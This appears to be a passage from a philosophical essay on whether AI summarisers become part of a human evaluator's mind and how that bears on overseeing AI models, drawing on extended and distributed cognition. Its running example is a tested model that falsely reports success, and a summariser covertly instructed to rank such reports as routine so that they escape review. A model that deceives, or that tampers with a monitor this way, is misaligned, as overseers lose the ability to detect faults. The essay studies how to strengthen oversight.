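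The summariser is a harder case for Adams and Aizawa than the notebook. To show that brains process information differently from devices, they pointed out that brains can use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and mobile phones could not. AI systems now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still say that these systems work on different principles from brains, but they would have to identify those principles and explain why they matter.

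Adams and Aizawa think that brain states do not get their meaning by convention, partly because people cannot pick out a particular set of neurons and agree on what it will mean. Nobody agreed on meanings for most of a language model's internal states either, since training produced them. If those states have content at all, it may not be derived in the relevant sense. The requirement for non-derived content might then exclude the stored summaries but not the processing that wrote them. But that would not make the processing part of the evaluator, because a system with non-derived content of its own might be a separate thinker.

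### Embedded cognition and the phone book

The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks that cognitive science can do without extended minds. His paper *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defends the embedded view and stresses that people often depend on outside props in unexpected ways. Suppose someone wants to speak to a friend, who is the only other person in the room. He can look for signs of life and turn towards them, without comparing everything in sight with a detailed mental picture of her. The room makes his task easier, and a psychologist who ignored it would misdescribe what his brain does, but it does not follow that the room is part of his mind. Similarly, a historian must know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

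Rupert argues that if the embedded view explains the same findings, scientists should prefer it because it requires a smaller change to what they already believe. His later paper, *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012), develops this argument from conservatism and simplicity.

He also argues that the extended mind would grow absurdly large, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. In 2004 almost anyone with a telephone could call directory assistance and have an operator look up a number. The operator was always available and easy to reach, and callers believed what they heard. By three of Clark and Chalmers's four criteria, Otto would therefore already believe the correct phone number of every listed person, including people he had never heard of.

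Their fourth criterion, past endorsement, would prevent this, but they are unsure that belief requires it. Rupert adds that conscious endorsement happens inside the person, so a theory that requires it gives the inside a special status. It then seems more natural to say that the person uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of the person's mind. The philosopher William Lycan suggests that the person need only have caused the outside record to exist, but Rupert says this would not help, because one keystroke can create an enormous database.

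The evaluator presses a button in the evening, and by morning the AI tool has put 6,000 summaries of runs on the server. If these summaries are her beliefs, then she already believes that the run ranked 3,000th was routine, even though she has never heard of that run and its summary is wrong.

Defenders of the extended mind can respond by adopting a much stricter test for belief than trust and glue. Wikforss allows that beliefs could extend in principle, but only if the outside item plays the full role that beliefs play in everyday explanations of what people do. An unread summary would probably fail this test, since nobody would explain the evaluator's behaviour by citing it. Defenders can also give up the claim that beliefs extend and keep only the overnight sorting as an extended process. This still supports the overlap argument, which needs only a shared part.

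Other writers sympathetic to the extended mind have also moved away from the original conditions, which Step 1 relies on. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further criterion. Even Clark no longer applies the original conditions everywhere. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) finds the trust and glue conditions ill-suited to smart homes and classrooms whose technology learns about people in the background.

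Rupert's other main argument comes from experiments on memory. In one common experiment, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that everyone has remarried and John is now with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this trouble. In another experiment, people who made up their own sentence linking "cow" and "ball" remembered the pair better than people who read a sentence written by someone else. Rupert sees no reason to expect this effect with a notebook. He concludes that internal memory and outside records are different kinds of thing, and that a category broad enough to cover both would explain very little.

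A functionalist can answer that these effects are quirks of human memory. If Inga never confused old couples with new ones, we would still say that she had a memory, and an excellent one. In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark argues more generally that the conservative view may hide much that is valuable about how brains, bodies and tools work together. Rupert's evidence therefore does not refute the extended view, but it does show that if we call the notebook "memory", much of what psychologists know about memory will not apply to it. In the evaluator's case, the extended view would have to explain something about her work that the embedded view cannot, and it is hard to think what that would be.

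In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler objects to the idea that minds can share parts. Suppose Otto and his twin, Ingo, both have Alzheimer's disease, keep one notebook and trust each other's entries completely. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it also holds Ingo's, and their minds overlap. Gertler finds this deeply troubling, partly because we seem to have a kind of access to our own beliefs that nobody else has. Step 4 of the overlap argument asserts a similar overlap, so anyone who agrees with Gertler can treat step 4 as a reason to reject step 1.

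Gertler's own solution is that a person's mind, strictly speaking, includes only what is going through it now. This excludes the unread summaries from the evaluator's mind, but it also excludes everything she remembers but is not thinking about, which is a lot to give up to keep the summariser out.

### Opie, Otis and the tested evaluator

Aizawa has also argued from a case about an exam, which the review journal NDPR (2018) retells. Opie goes to class, does the reading, studies hard and scores 92. Otis does none of this, but he also scores 92 by secretly looking at notecards onto which he has copied the material. When his professor asks how he did so well, Otis replies that his cards meet the trust-and-glue conditions and are no different from the calculators that everyone could use, and she fails him. Aizawa concludes that a real cognitive capacity must involve particular ways of handling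 representations with non-derived content, and that Otis lacks the capacity the exam was meant to measure.

Otis's case is less decisive than it looks, because he broke a rule and the professor could fail him for that even if the cards were part of his mind. The reviewer suggests that credit may work differently in education than elsewhere. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, ties credit to owning an ability, and according to NDPR he thinks ownership depends on the right functional integration. Ben Kotzee, in the same volume, would give students credit for learning to use a technology correctly. Otis might deserve a little credit of that kind, but not a pass in the subject.

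Suppose the testing body certifies evaluators with 100 transcripts that it has already classified. Maya reads them herself and gets 92 right. Lena runs them through the summariser, copies its verdicts and also gets 92. If Lena will always have the summariser and future transcripts resemble these, her score predicts her future results as well as Maya's score predicts Maya's. But the testing body also needs to know what will happen when the summariser is wrong. Maya has shown that she can recognise most deception when she reads a transcript, so she has some chance of noticing that a summary doesn't fit it. Lena's score is no evidence that she could do the same, because she copied the summariser's verdicts.

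So it is reasonable to want a certificate to cover more than how well a person and her tool perform together, even if the tool is part of her mind. The testing body could plant false summaries in the exam and see who catches them. It would also have to repeat the exam, because skills can fade. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that generative AI may reduce students' own cognitive activity. Similarly, an evaluator who seldom reads transcripts could become less able to judge them.

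### Changing the part and changing the whole

Some philosophers hope to use the mutual manipulability test to decide what counts as part of a mind. Under this test, something is a component of a mechanism if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole does also changes it. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short research proposal that credits the test to a 2012 paper by Kaplan, applies it to people who work with language models. A researcher alters the model's memory or training and looks for changes in the person's reasoning, then alters the person's goals or instructions and looks for changes in the model.

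Applying the test to the evaluator first requires choosing the whole. Here, the whole is the evaluation, from the finished transcripts to the recommendation, and the summariser is the candidate part.

The upward test changes the part, here the summariser, to see whether the evaluation changes. An experimenter secretly instructs the summariser to treat false reports of success as routine. Several transcripts drop out of the top 60, so the evaluator never reads them and recommends release when she would otherwise have objected.

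The downward test changes the whole, here the evaluation. Suppose the testing body asks the evaluator to look for sabotage instead of deception. She rewrites her instructions to the summariser, which then attends to different passages and produces different scores. Changing the evaluation has changed the summariser, so the summariser passes the test in both directions.

Other things around her desk pass too:

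| Candidate part | Does changing it change the evaluation? | Does changing the evaluation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser | Yes | Yes |
| The finished transcripts | Yes | No, they are already written |
| The model under test, if she can order new runs | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague who answers her questions | Yes | Yes |

The third row is awkward for anyone who wants to use the test to decide what is part of a mind. If the evaluator can order new runs, the model being evaluated is as much a component of the evaluation as the summariser is. By the same reasoning, a patient who answers a doctor's questions can reasonably be called a component of the examination, but that does not make the patient part of the doctor.

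Applying the test to a narrower whole, such as the evaluator's own reasoning, does not help. Changing the summariser changes her reasoning, and changing her reasoning changes what the summariser does, but the same would be true of two separate things that influence each other. These results are therefore equally expected on the embedded and extended views. Adams and Aizawa also asked whether the parts of a system do any thinking, and the test cannot show that they do.

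Under the research proposal, a person and an AI system count as an extended cognitive system only if they influence each other and are also highly integrated on several of eight dimensions taken from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. This might distinguish the summariser from a colleague she consults once a month. But someone has to decide how much integration is enough, and the proposal has no experimental results to guide that decision. Smart's *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes five problems that philosophers must solve before they can explain extended cognition in terms of mechanisms.

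### Moving the task out of the person

The views so far agree that the evaluator does the thinking, but disagree about whether the summariser is part of it. *The Extracted Mind* (Loock, 2024) proposes instead that advanced tools can take cognitive states, processes and skills out of a person. On this view, cognition normally stays within its usual bounds, but some of it can move into a tool. Loock presents this as a stronger critique of the extended mind than the claim that cognition stays in the head.

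The evaluator used to read transcripts herself to look for deception. Now the summariser searches 6,000 transcripts and she receives the result. On the extended view, her thinking has grown to include that search, but if Loock is right, she no longer does most of the searching.

Extraction makes oversight a different activity, but not a hopeless one. If the summariser has taken over most of the monitoring, the evaluator can still intervene, but what she can usefully monitor is the summariser. She could do this by reading a random sample of the 5,940 transcripts outside the top 60. If the summariser missed deception in 60 of them, reading 300 would give her about a 95 per cent chance of opening at least one of those 60. This would take her 50 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to read everything.

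It does make her remaining skill more important, because opening the right transcript is useless if she can no longer recognise deception in it. If she now depends on the tool for that skill as well as for the task, she can still sign the recommendation, but someone else would have to check the summariser.

### How an outside tool can mislead

If any of these critics is right, the evaluator and the model under test remain separate, and the summariser might be more like a speaker or an instrument than a part of her. The overlap argument would then fail, but the summariser's mistakes could still mislead her.

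Gertler describes a case in which somebody secretly swaps Otto's notebook for a copy that puts the museum on 51st Street, and returns the original after about an hour. That is too short a time for the copy to become part of Otto's mind under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. But if he consults it on his way to the museum, he will go to the wrong street, just as he would if his own notebook contained the error. In a more extreme case, an evil demon controls the thoughts of a woman named Elsa. Gertler argues that the demon is clearly outside her mind even though it controls her completely.

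These thought experiments show that being outside a mind doesn't limit how much something can influence it, though they can't show how often tools mislead real evaluators. An overseer who accepts the embedded view should expect such influence, since on that view people depend on outside tools more than they realise. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has raised a related worry about trust against Clark.

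The evaluator can question the summariser more easily if it is separate from her. Gertler points out that when Elsa wonders whether a demon controls her, she is wondering about something other than herself. The evaluator can wonder about the summariser in the same way, and she can replace it without thinking of this as changing her own mind. But this helps only if she does question it. If she is sure that the summariser is only a tool and never opens a transcript outside the top 60, she will miss the false report at number 3,000, as she would if the summariser were part of her.

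## The case that oversight belongs to a whole system of people and machines

The extended and embedded views both concern whether a tool is part of one person's mind. Researchers in distributed cognition study a larger unit, such as the people and instruments on a ship's bridge or in an airliner's cockpit, and how it takes in, stores and acts on information. On this view, the evaluator and her summariser are both parts of a testing process, and the practical question is how well that process finds deception. A defender of AI-assisted oversight could then accept that overseer and overseen belong to one system, but deny that this prevents one from checking the other.

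### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, a qualified commercial pilot, observed over 100 flights from airline cockpits. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, prepares to land. A jet's wings work best at high speed, so to fly slowly the pilots extend slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the aircraft risks a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift.

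About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot flies while the other reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel and opens a booklet of printed cards to the one for the closest weight. In Hutchins's example, the panel shows 121,600 pounds. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully out. The second pilot reads the speeds aloud and the first repeats them. Each pilot then marks those speeds on their own dial by sliding small markers, called speed bugs, around its edge. Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle.

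Hutchins takes the cockpit as his unit of analysis, partly because he can watch much of what happens in it. A psychologist has to infer what a pilot remembers, but anyone can see a card or a speed bug. Speed bugs let a pilot check whether a needle is close to a marker, which is easier than recalling a number and comparing it with the dial. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as people usually do, because they replace this memory task and do not improve the pilot's memory. He concludes that the cockpit remembers the speeds, and that the pilots' own memories are only part of how it does so.

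Clark and Chalmers would ask whether the speed bug is part of the pilot's mind. Hutchins can explain the landing without answering that question. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, he later proposed moving attention from local examples of extended mind to the wider cultural settings in which people think.

The same speeds appear on the card, in speech, on two dials and probably in both pilots' memories. On the final approach, each pilot compares the bugs on their own dial with the other pilot's and with the card. If one of them misheard a number, the copies will disagree. But if the second pilot opened the booklet at the wrong weight, both pilots could copy the wrong speeds perfectly, and every copy would agree. To find this mistake, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the nearby fuel panel, or remember that an aircraft this heavy normally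 lands faster.

The evaluator also has many copies, because the scores, the ranking, the summaries and the charts she prepares for her director all come from the summariser. If they agree, she knows that nobody made a copying error. To find out whether the summariser was right about a run, she has to open the transcript, which serves the same purpose for her as the fuel panel does for the pilots.

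### Where a ship's navigators catch their errors

Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, studied navigation teams on several large naval ships. In open water one person can usually navigate alone, but near a harbour the work is too much for one person, so a team takes over. Bearing observers look at landmarks through telescopic sights and report the direction of each as a three-digit number. Another team member, the plotter, draws these bearings as lines on a chart to find the ship's position.

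The teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but they caught and corrected nearly all of them before the results left the team. An officer who saw only the final positions would not have suspected how many mistakes the teams had made. The study shows that a group can be much more accurate than its members, but we can't use it to estimate how often such systems fail, because Seifert and Hutchins do not report how many errors they counted and every team they watched was doing its job satisfactorily.

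The plotting method is part of the explanation. Two bearing lines cross at a point even if one is wrong, so they don't reveal an error. The navigators therefore use three, which normally form a small triangle. At five nautical miles, a bearing that is three degrees out shifts its line by about 485 metres, and the triangle grows. The plotter can then see that something is wrong, though not necessarily which observer made the mistake.

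Seifert and Hutchins list four things a person needs in order to detect someone else's error:

- Access: she can see the behaviour or some sign of it.
- Knowledge: she knows how the work should go or what result to expect.
- Attention: she is monitoring the work and has time to do so.
- Perspective: she looks at the work in a way that makes this kind of error noticeable.

Perspective explains why the plotter catches errors that the observers miss. An observer can treat a bearing as three digits to read from a scale, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction and can see when it makes no sense. In the evaluator's case, the summariser's description of the run ranked 3,000th fails the first condition, access, because she never opens the transcript. If a colleague gave her the transcript with the summary, she would have access but might still read the false report of success as routine, because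 she would be looking at it from the summariser's perspective.

The knowledge needed to catch errors came from the way the navy trained people. New sailors began with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and moved on to jobs that used the results, so someone in a position to see a bearing error had usually taken bearings himself. In one incident the ship was directly west of the harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how far west it could continue and still return by four o'clock. He marked a spot four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. An experienced sailor watching him saw at once that this could not be right. If the ship was already one hour out, it would take three more hours to reach the mark, leaving one hour for a four-hour journey home. In that case, the ship could continue west for only an hour and a half.

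When a testing body gives all its transcripts to a summariser, new evaluators no longer learn what deception looks like by reading them. The current evaluator may have read thousands of transcripts before the summariser was introduced, but her successor will not have, and so might not recognise an error even with access to it.

Some ships also had an officer called the evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the others and judged the quality of their results but did none of the calculations. In Seifert and Hutchins's view, someone in this role has more attention for other people's errors but often finds them later than someone involved in the work would, and the team has one fewer skilled person to do the work. They knew of no way to measure which arrangement was better. The evaluator checked the ship's system while being as much a member of it as anyone else.

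### Systems, joint systems and nodes

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reached a similar position through engineering, in the field of human factors, which studies how people work with equipment. In the early 1980s they proposed treating an operator and a machine as one joint cognitive system, and asking whether the two together keep control of the process they are running. If power station operators misread an alarm, an engineer working in this tradition would look at the alarm, the operators' training and the other demands on them at that moment, rather than accept human error as the whole explanation. The same engineer would judge the summariser by how well the evaluator finds deception while using it. The evaluator could do poorly even if the summariser did well on its own.

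The example of the cockpit suggests that oversight can survive when the overseer and the overseen system are parts of one larger system. Both pilots belong to the cockpit, but neither is part of the other, and each can catch the other's mistakes. The overlap argument requires the overseer and the overseen system to share a part, and two things can belong to the same whole without sharing one.

The defender must also accept that a system can work well without anyone overseeing it. A company's model, staff and filters might together produce very few harmful results even though nobody in the company has the power to stop the model. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, no one there has the causal power of an effective overseer. Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as a deliberate human activity, which excludes cases where errors merely happen to cancel out. So the claim that oversight belongs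 to the whole system is best understood as a claim about how people manage to oversee. Some of the people in the system must still have the job of checking and the power to act.

The philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a system so large that this might become impossible. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she argues that increasingly capable and closely linked AI services will form one or more "global brain" networks, which process information on a planetary scale and may develop goals of their own. People become "d-nodes" (dynamical nodes), which send information into the network and receive feedback from it. A person scrolling through social media does both, because the platform learns from her behaviour and changes what it shows her, whereas a fixed camera filming a beach only sends information. Schneider does not say that a global brain already exists, partly because governments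 may be running networks that the public cannot see, but she expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue.

Schneider describes two problems for oversight. The first, which she calls the megasystem control problem, is that each company tries to make its own products safe, but products from competing companies interact and nobody has authority over the result. She compares studying one chatbot to studying one bird in order to understand a flock. The second is that one app can serve several networks at once, so she thinks it will become hard even for specialists to say where a network begins and ends.

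The evaluator could run into the second problem even without a global brain. Suppose she chooses a rival company's summariser to avoid relying on the model under test. The rival sends unusually long transcripts to a subcontractor, which uses the model under test. She is then relying on the model she meant to avoid, and nothing on her screen shows it, so she can't tell whether step 3 of the overlap argument is true.

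Schneider also distinguishes being a node in an AI network from having an extended mind. She suspects that using a laptop does not extend anyone's mind, though a well-integrated brain implant might. If so, people could be deeply entangled in an AI network while their minds stayed in their heads. Even if critics of the extended mind are right, then, people could be just as hard to protect from the network's influence.

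Her evidence that networks will develop unplanned behaviour is weaker. She cites an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which teams of AI agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. This shows that agents can find strategies nobody designed, but it gives little reason to think that commercial services will acquire shared goals. And if everyone with a phone is a node in the same network, being a node cannot explain why one overseer is worse than another. We would still have to examine what information reaches each overseer and what each can do about it.

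### When communication makes checking worse

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used computer simulations to test the intuitive idea that people in one system would check each other better if they communicated more. He represented each person as a constraint-satisfaction network, a set of linked units in which compatible beliefs strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other.

Smart, Sycara and Klapiscak use a separate model of the same general kind in *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Collective Sensemaking*. In one simple example, a network has six units: "has fur", "meows", "cat", "has feathers", "tweets" and "bird". When the experimenter activates "has feathers", the activity of "tweets" and "bird" rises over the following cycles, and the activity of the three cat units falls. The network settles on the interpretation that best fits the evidence and its background knowledge.

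Each network in Hutchins's simulation could settle on either of two interpretations. Without communication, the result depended on how the network's units were linked, what evidence reached it and which units were active at the start, so networks that differed in any of these respects could settle on different interpretations. Each network also had a confirmation bias, giving less weight to evidence for one interpretation once it leaned towards the other.

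Hutchins then linked the networks, so that activity in one could affect activity in another. A modeller can vary which networks communicate with each other, which beliefs they communicate, how persuasive they are and when they start. In extracts republished as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), Hutchins reports restarting the community repeatedly and making the networks more persuasive each time. Groups of them quickly settled on one interpretation or the other, and after that they responded only a little to new evidence. He concluded that richer communication can make a group worse, and that a single mind made of many closely connected people would have a stronger confirmation bias than any of them.

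A much simpler model shows why timing matters. Three evaluators judge the same transcript of a deceptive run, and each has a leaning between −1 (certain it was routine) and +1 (certain it was deceptive). In every round, each evaluator's leaning is multiplied by 1.5, because leanings reinforce themselves, and then rises by 0.1 for the evidence. If the evaluators are talking, each also adds the average leaning of the other two from the previous round. Leanings cannot go beyond −1 or +1. Ana starts at −0.6, perhaps because she has just read a reassuring summary, while Ben and Carl start at +0.1.

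| When they talk | Ana ends at | Ben and Carl end at |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | +1 |
| From the first round | −1 | −1 |
| From the fifth round | +1 | +1 |

If Ana, Ben and Carl talk from the start, Ana's strong opinion outweighs the evidence before the other two can absorb it. Ben and Carl are at 0 after one round and −0.25 after two, and they eventually reach −1. If all three wait four rounds before talking, Ben and Carl reach +1 independently and then persuade Ana together. The evidence and the persuasiveness are the same in both cases.

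These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give other results. If Ana had started with a strong leaning towards the truth, early talk would have helped everyone reach it sooner. More serious models have the same limitation. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor examined earlier simulations in which communities of researchers did better with fewer connections, and found that this benefit did not hold up when they changed the parameters. So there is no general rule that overseers should talk less.

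Hutchins cites some evidence from real groups. In a 1982 study by Buckhout, people who had witnessed the same crime described the suspect together. The group descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but also contained significantly more wrong details. An evaluation team might accept extra errors for a fuller description when it is looking for leads, but not when it is deciding whether a model deceives people.

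The summariser's score reaches the evaluator early and is persuasive. Before seeing any scores, she could read some transcripts and write down her own judgment, which is the remedy for anchoring that Sterz and colleagues discuss. Two evaluators could do this separately and then compare their judgments. Some information should still come early. Pilots set their speed bugs well before landing because they will be too busy later, and a warning that the summariser has stopped working should reach the evaluator immediately.

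Deciding whose job it is to check may also help. When several evaluators could open the same low-ranked transcript, each may assume that another has. The sailors whom Seifert and Hutchins watched seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work they could contribute to, but people with a heavy workload may have too little attention to spare for this. A testing body could guard against both problems by having one person do nothing but check, as the navy's evaluator did.

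### Who answers for a missed fault

Suppose the company releases the model, it reports to a customer that a failed backup worked, and the customer loses a year of records. The transcript ranked 3,000th contained a false report of success, which was a sign of this same fault, but the testing process missed it. If oversight belongs to the whole system, perhaps responsibility does too, and that could easily leave nobody responsible.

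The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted that cognition can be distributed across people and instruments, but thought that agency and responsibility should be attributed only to the people. A space telescope, its computers and a team of astronomers can produce a picture of a distant galaxy that no astronomer could produce alone. That does not mean that the telescope knows anything about galaxies, or that the whole system has intentions or deserves blame. Giere saw little to gain from applying those concepts to the system, since we can explain how it works without them.

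Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes three ways a success can depend on others. In the first, an individual succeeds largely through her own skill, with support from other people or instruments. In the second, other people's thinking becomes part of her own extended process, but the success is still largely hers. In the third, the success belongs to the group and cannot be divided among its members, and Pritchard uses the term "distributed cognition" only for this case. He does not deny that it happens, but he thinks that anyone who claims it has to show why neither of the more modest descriptions is enough. We can credit an evaluator whose skill explains much of a correct verdict without supposing that the testing body has a mind, though it is harder to say what she would be credited for if she only passes on the summariser's ranking.

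Some defenders of the extended mind also separate the mind from the person. On their view, Otto and his notebook together form a larger thinker, which believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto himself believes it only after he has looked. They argue that when the navigation team works out a ship's position, nobody thinks one sailor has grown to include the others and their charts. A person with a single tool is the smallest case of distributed cognition, so there is no reason to think that she grows either. They can add that Otto still has Alzheimer's disease. The notebook makes up for his poor memory without curing it, which would be odd if the notebook were literally his memory.

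This view also answers some objections to the extended mind. Otis, who copied his exam answers from notecards, doesn't know any chemistry, although Otis and his cards together may. Likewise, the evaluator doesn't believe 6,000 summaries she has never read, although she and the summariser together may. But the view implies that there are many more thinkers than we normally count, perhaps one more for every person with a phone. Defenders can reduce the number by treating a person and all her closely connected tools as a single larger thinker. Critics may still feel that little remains of the original idea, because no person's own mind extends into her tools.

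Like the hybrid reading of the extended mind, this view blocks step 4 of the overlap argument if the overseer is the evaluator herself. But she can't excuse herself by saying that the larger thinker made the decision, because the testing body gave the job to her.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system, and both can be applied to the missed fault. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

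Tracking failed in this case, whether or not anyone is to blame. People wanted the process to stop the release of a model that hides its failures, and the transcripts contained evidence of such a model. But the process responded to the summariser's scores, which did not reflect that evidence.

Tracing depends on who knew what. If the summariser's developer had found that it often treats false reports of success as routine, and told no one, the developer would be responsible. If the developer had warned the testing body, and its director had decided to save money by not sampling any low-ranked transcripts, the director would be responsible. The evaluator would share the responsibility if she had read the warning and recommended release without mentioning it. But if nobody had measured how often the summariser misses deception, and everyone assumed that somebody else had, each person would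 have understood only part of the process, and perhaps no one would have understood enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

### When responsibility is only a signature

Critics can reply that responsibility without understanding is nominal. On Giere's view the summariser is not responsible, but this does not guarantee that some person is. The evaluator reads 60 of 6,000 transcripts and signs for all of them. If she had no way to know what was in the other 5,940, her signature determines who will be punished for a mistake but does not make the mistake less likely.

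Woods described this problem in early expert systems, programs that gave specialised advice. The machine proposed a solution, and a person had to accept or reject it without being able to work it out herself. She was responsible for the decision but had little real authority over it. Sterz and colleagues would agree that something is missing, since they treat sufficient knowledge of the situation as a condition of moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also agree, because tracing requires a person who understands.

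A defender of the system view can answer that understanding the process is often enough. A ship's captain does not take bearings, but he knows that a position comes from three lines and that a large triangle where they cross means the position is unreliable, and he can slow the ship while the team takes new bearings. Similarly, the testing body's director could know which conclusions depend on the summariser, see the results of regular random samples and have the power to delay a release. This would take far less time than reading 6,000 transcripts, and it would give people a good reason to hold the director responsible.

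I find this answer convincing for the captain, who probably learned the earlier jobs before he commanded anyone.

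## The case for treating AI output as testimony, advice or an instrument reading

The testing body's director may never have read a transcript. She relies on the evaluator's word for what the runs contained, but nobody concludes that the evaluator is part of her mind. People rely in the same way on a stranger's directions, a lawyer's advice or a thermometer reading. In each case the person is distinct from what she relies on.

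The evaluator could treat a summary from her summariser as testimony, which a speaker offers for others to believe on the speaker's word, or as advice to weigh with her other reasons. She could also treat the deception score as an instrument reading, like that of a fuel gauge. A speaker, an adviser and a gauge are all separate from the person who uses them. So, as on the embedded view, the evaluator and the model under test would have no part in common.

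These descriptions do not refute the extended-mind thesis, because its defenders can say that a familiar instrument sometimes becomes part of its user. Pritchard imagines a scientist who maps deep space with the Hubble telescope. At first she has to think about how to point it and what the data mean, and the telescope only supports her thinking. If she later becomes fluent enough to talk of "seeing" the cosmos through it, Pritchard thinks the telescope may have become part of her thinking. So to restore the separation between herself and the summariser, the evaluator has to treat it as a gauge as well as call it one.

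### What a speaker offers

Suppose a colleague, Dan, tells the evaluator that he has read run 4,112 and that it is routine. He intends to inform her. He is also accountable for what he says, so if he never opened the transcript, he has done something wrong even if the run turns out to be routine. And he offers her an assurance, inviting her to take his word and save ten minutes. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's *Epistemically engineered environments* compares the assurance in an assertion to a promise.

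Most philosophers who write about testimony think that only people can give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions: testifiers have intentions, we can judge them as rational and responsible, and we can trust them. Trust here means more than reliance because, as Annette Baier observed, people we trust can betray us, whereas a machine that breaks only disappoints us. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

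Trust of this kind still requires some effort from the listener. Pritchard describes a scientist who relies on a teammate for the calibration readings of their equipment. She knows the teammate's credentials and track record, and she knows enough about such readings to notice an obvious error. Pritchard thinks she can gain knowledge this way and deserves some of the credit for it. The evaluator could rely on Dan in the same way. Whether she could also rely on the summariser like this depends partly on whether a language model's output can count as testimony.

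### Whether a language model can testify

In the forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT argues that text from a language model cannot be treated as testimony because nobody has staked a reputation on it or will go on thinking about the question. When people make assertions, we remember who has been right before, ask follow-up questions and trace claims to their source. In one of the essay's examples, David considers ostracising Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both repeating what Eve told them, David has only one accuser's word to go on.

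Some of this exaggerates the contrast. The evaluator can question a summariser more easily than a book, and she mainly wants a summary to match the transcript. But TsviBT also argues that even if language models have minds, text that one of them wrote is not the testimony of the person who publishes it. If the evaluator pastes the summariser's conclusion into her recommendation, the company receives what looks like her own view, although she has not formed one.

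Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, look for a middle position. Their example of the problem is an airport loudspeaker that announces a departure time. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls such announcements "fake testimony", yet she agrees that a traveller who learns that the voice is automatic still has good reason to believe it. Freiman and Miller call this sort of output quasi-assertion, or quasi-testimony. It works like an assertion under some conditions, but it differs from a human one in four ways:

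- Machines are not imaginative or playful.
- They follow scripts and cannot easily change context.
- They make different mistakes. A small error in the input can produce a large one in the output, and automatic checks look for irregular data without asking whether the result makes sense.
- They lack the moral worth of a human speaker.

The first two differences are weaker now, since current language models can joke and move between subjects easily. The third still matters to the evaluator because she has learned over a lifetime how people sound when they are guessing or hiding something, and a false summary may show none of those signs.

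Freiman (2023) also proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, for what people come to believe from machines that use ordinary language. The category is meant to reflect both that the source is not human and that its output is a statement that can be true or false. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that this is only a sketch, since Freiman does not explain when a technology-based belief is justified. Overseers who rely on AI need to know when such beliefs are justified.

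Freiman's later term, AI-testimony, applies to output that meets three conditions. The output must state something, a machine must generate and deliver it without another person's direct involvement, and it must strike the recipient as similar to what a human would produce. The summariser's paragraph about a run is therefore AI-testimony, but its score and ranking are not, because a number between 0 and 10 doesn't read like a person's statement. The evaluator gets both kinds of output from one tool but may need to treat them differently. None of the conditions requires accuracy, so a fluent summary that leaves out a false report can still be AI-testimony.

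Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, starts instead with how people behave. We treat a thermometer as a mere source of information, but we treat a person as an informant, whom we challenge, correct and hold to standards. Petruzella argues that most people treat AI systems as informants too. They argue with a chatbot, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction and get annoyed when it is evasive. If so, they are in practice treating its output as testimony and taking on commitments by doing so, whatever the system is like inside. Petruzella objects that people then stop treating the system this way, without a good reason, when it makes claims about its own inner states.

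This is a demand for consistency, and someone can meet it in either direction. Petruzella accepts that researchers may treat all AI output as data to verify. This seems the better choice for an overseer, because the habits of conversation could mislead her. Suppose she tells the summariser it was wrong about run 812 and it apologises. If it would have apologised just as readily when it was right, the apology is not evidence about run 812.

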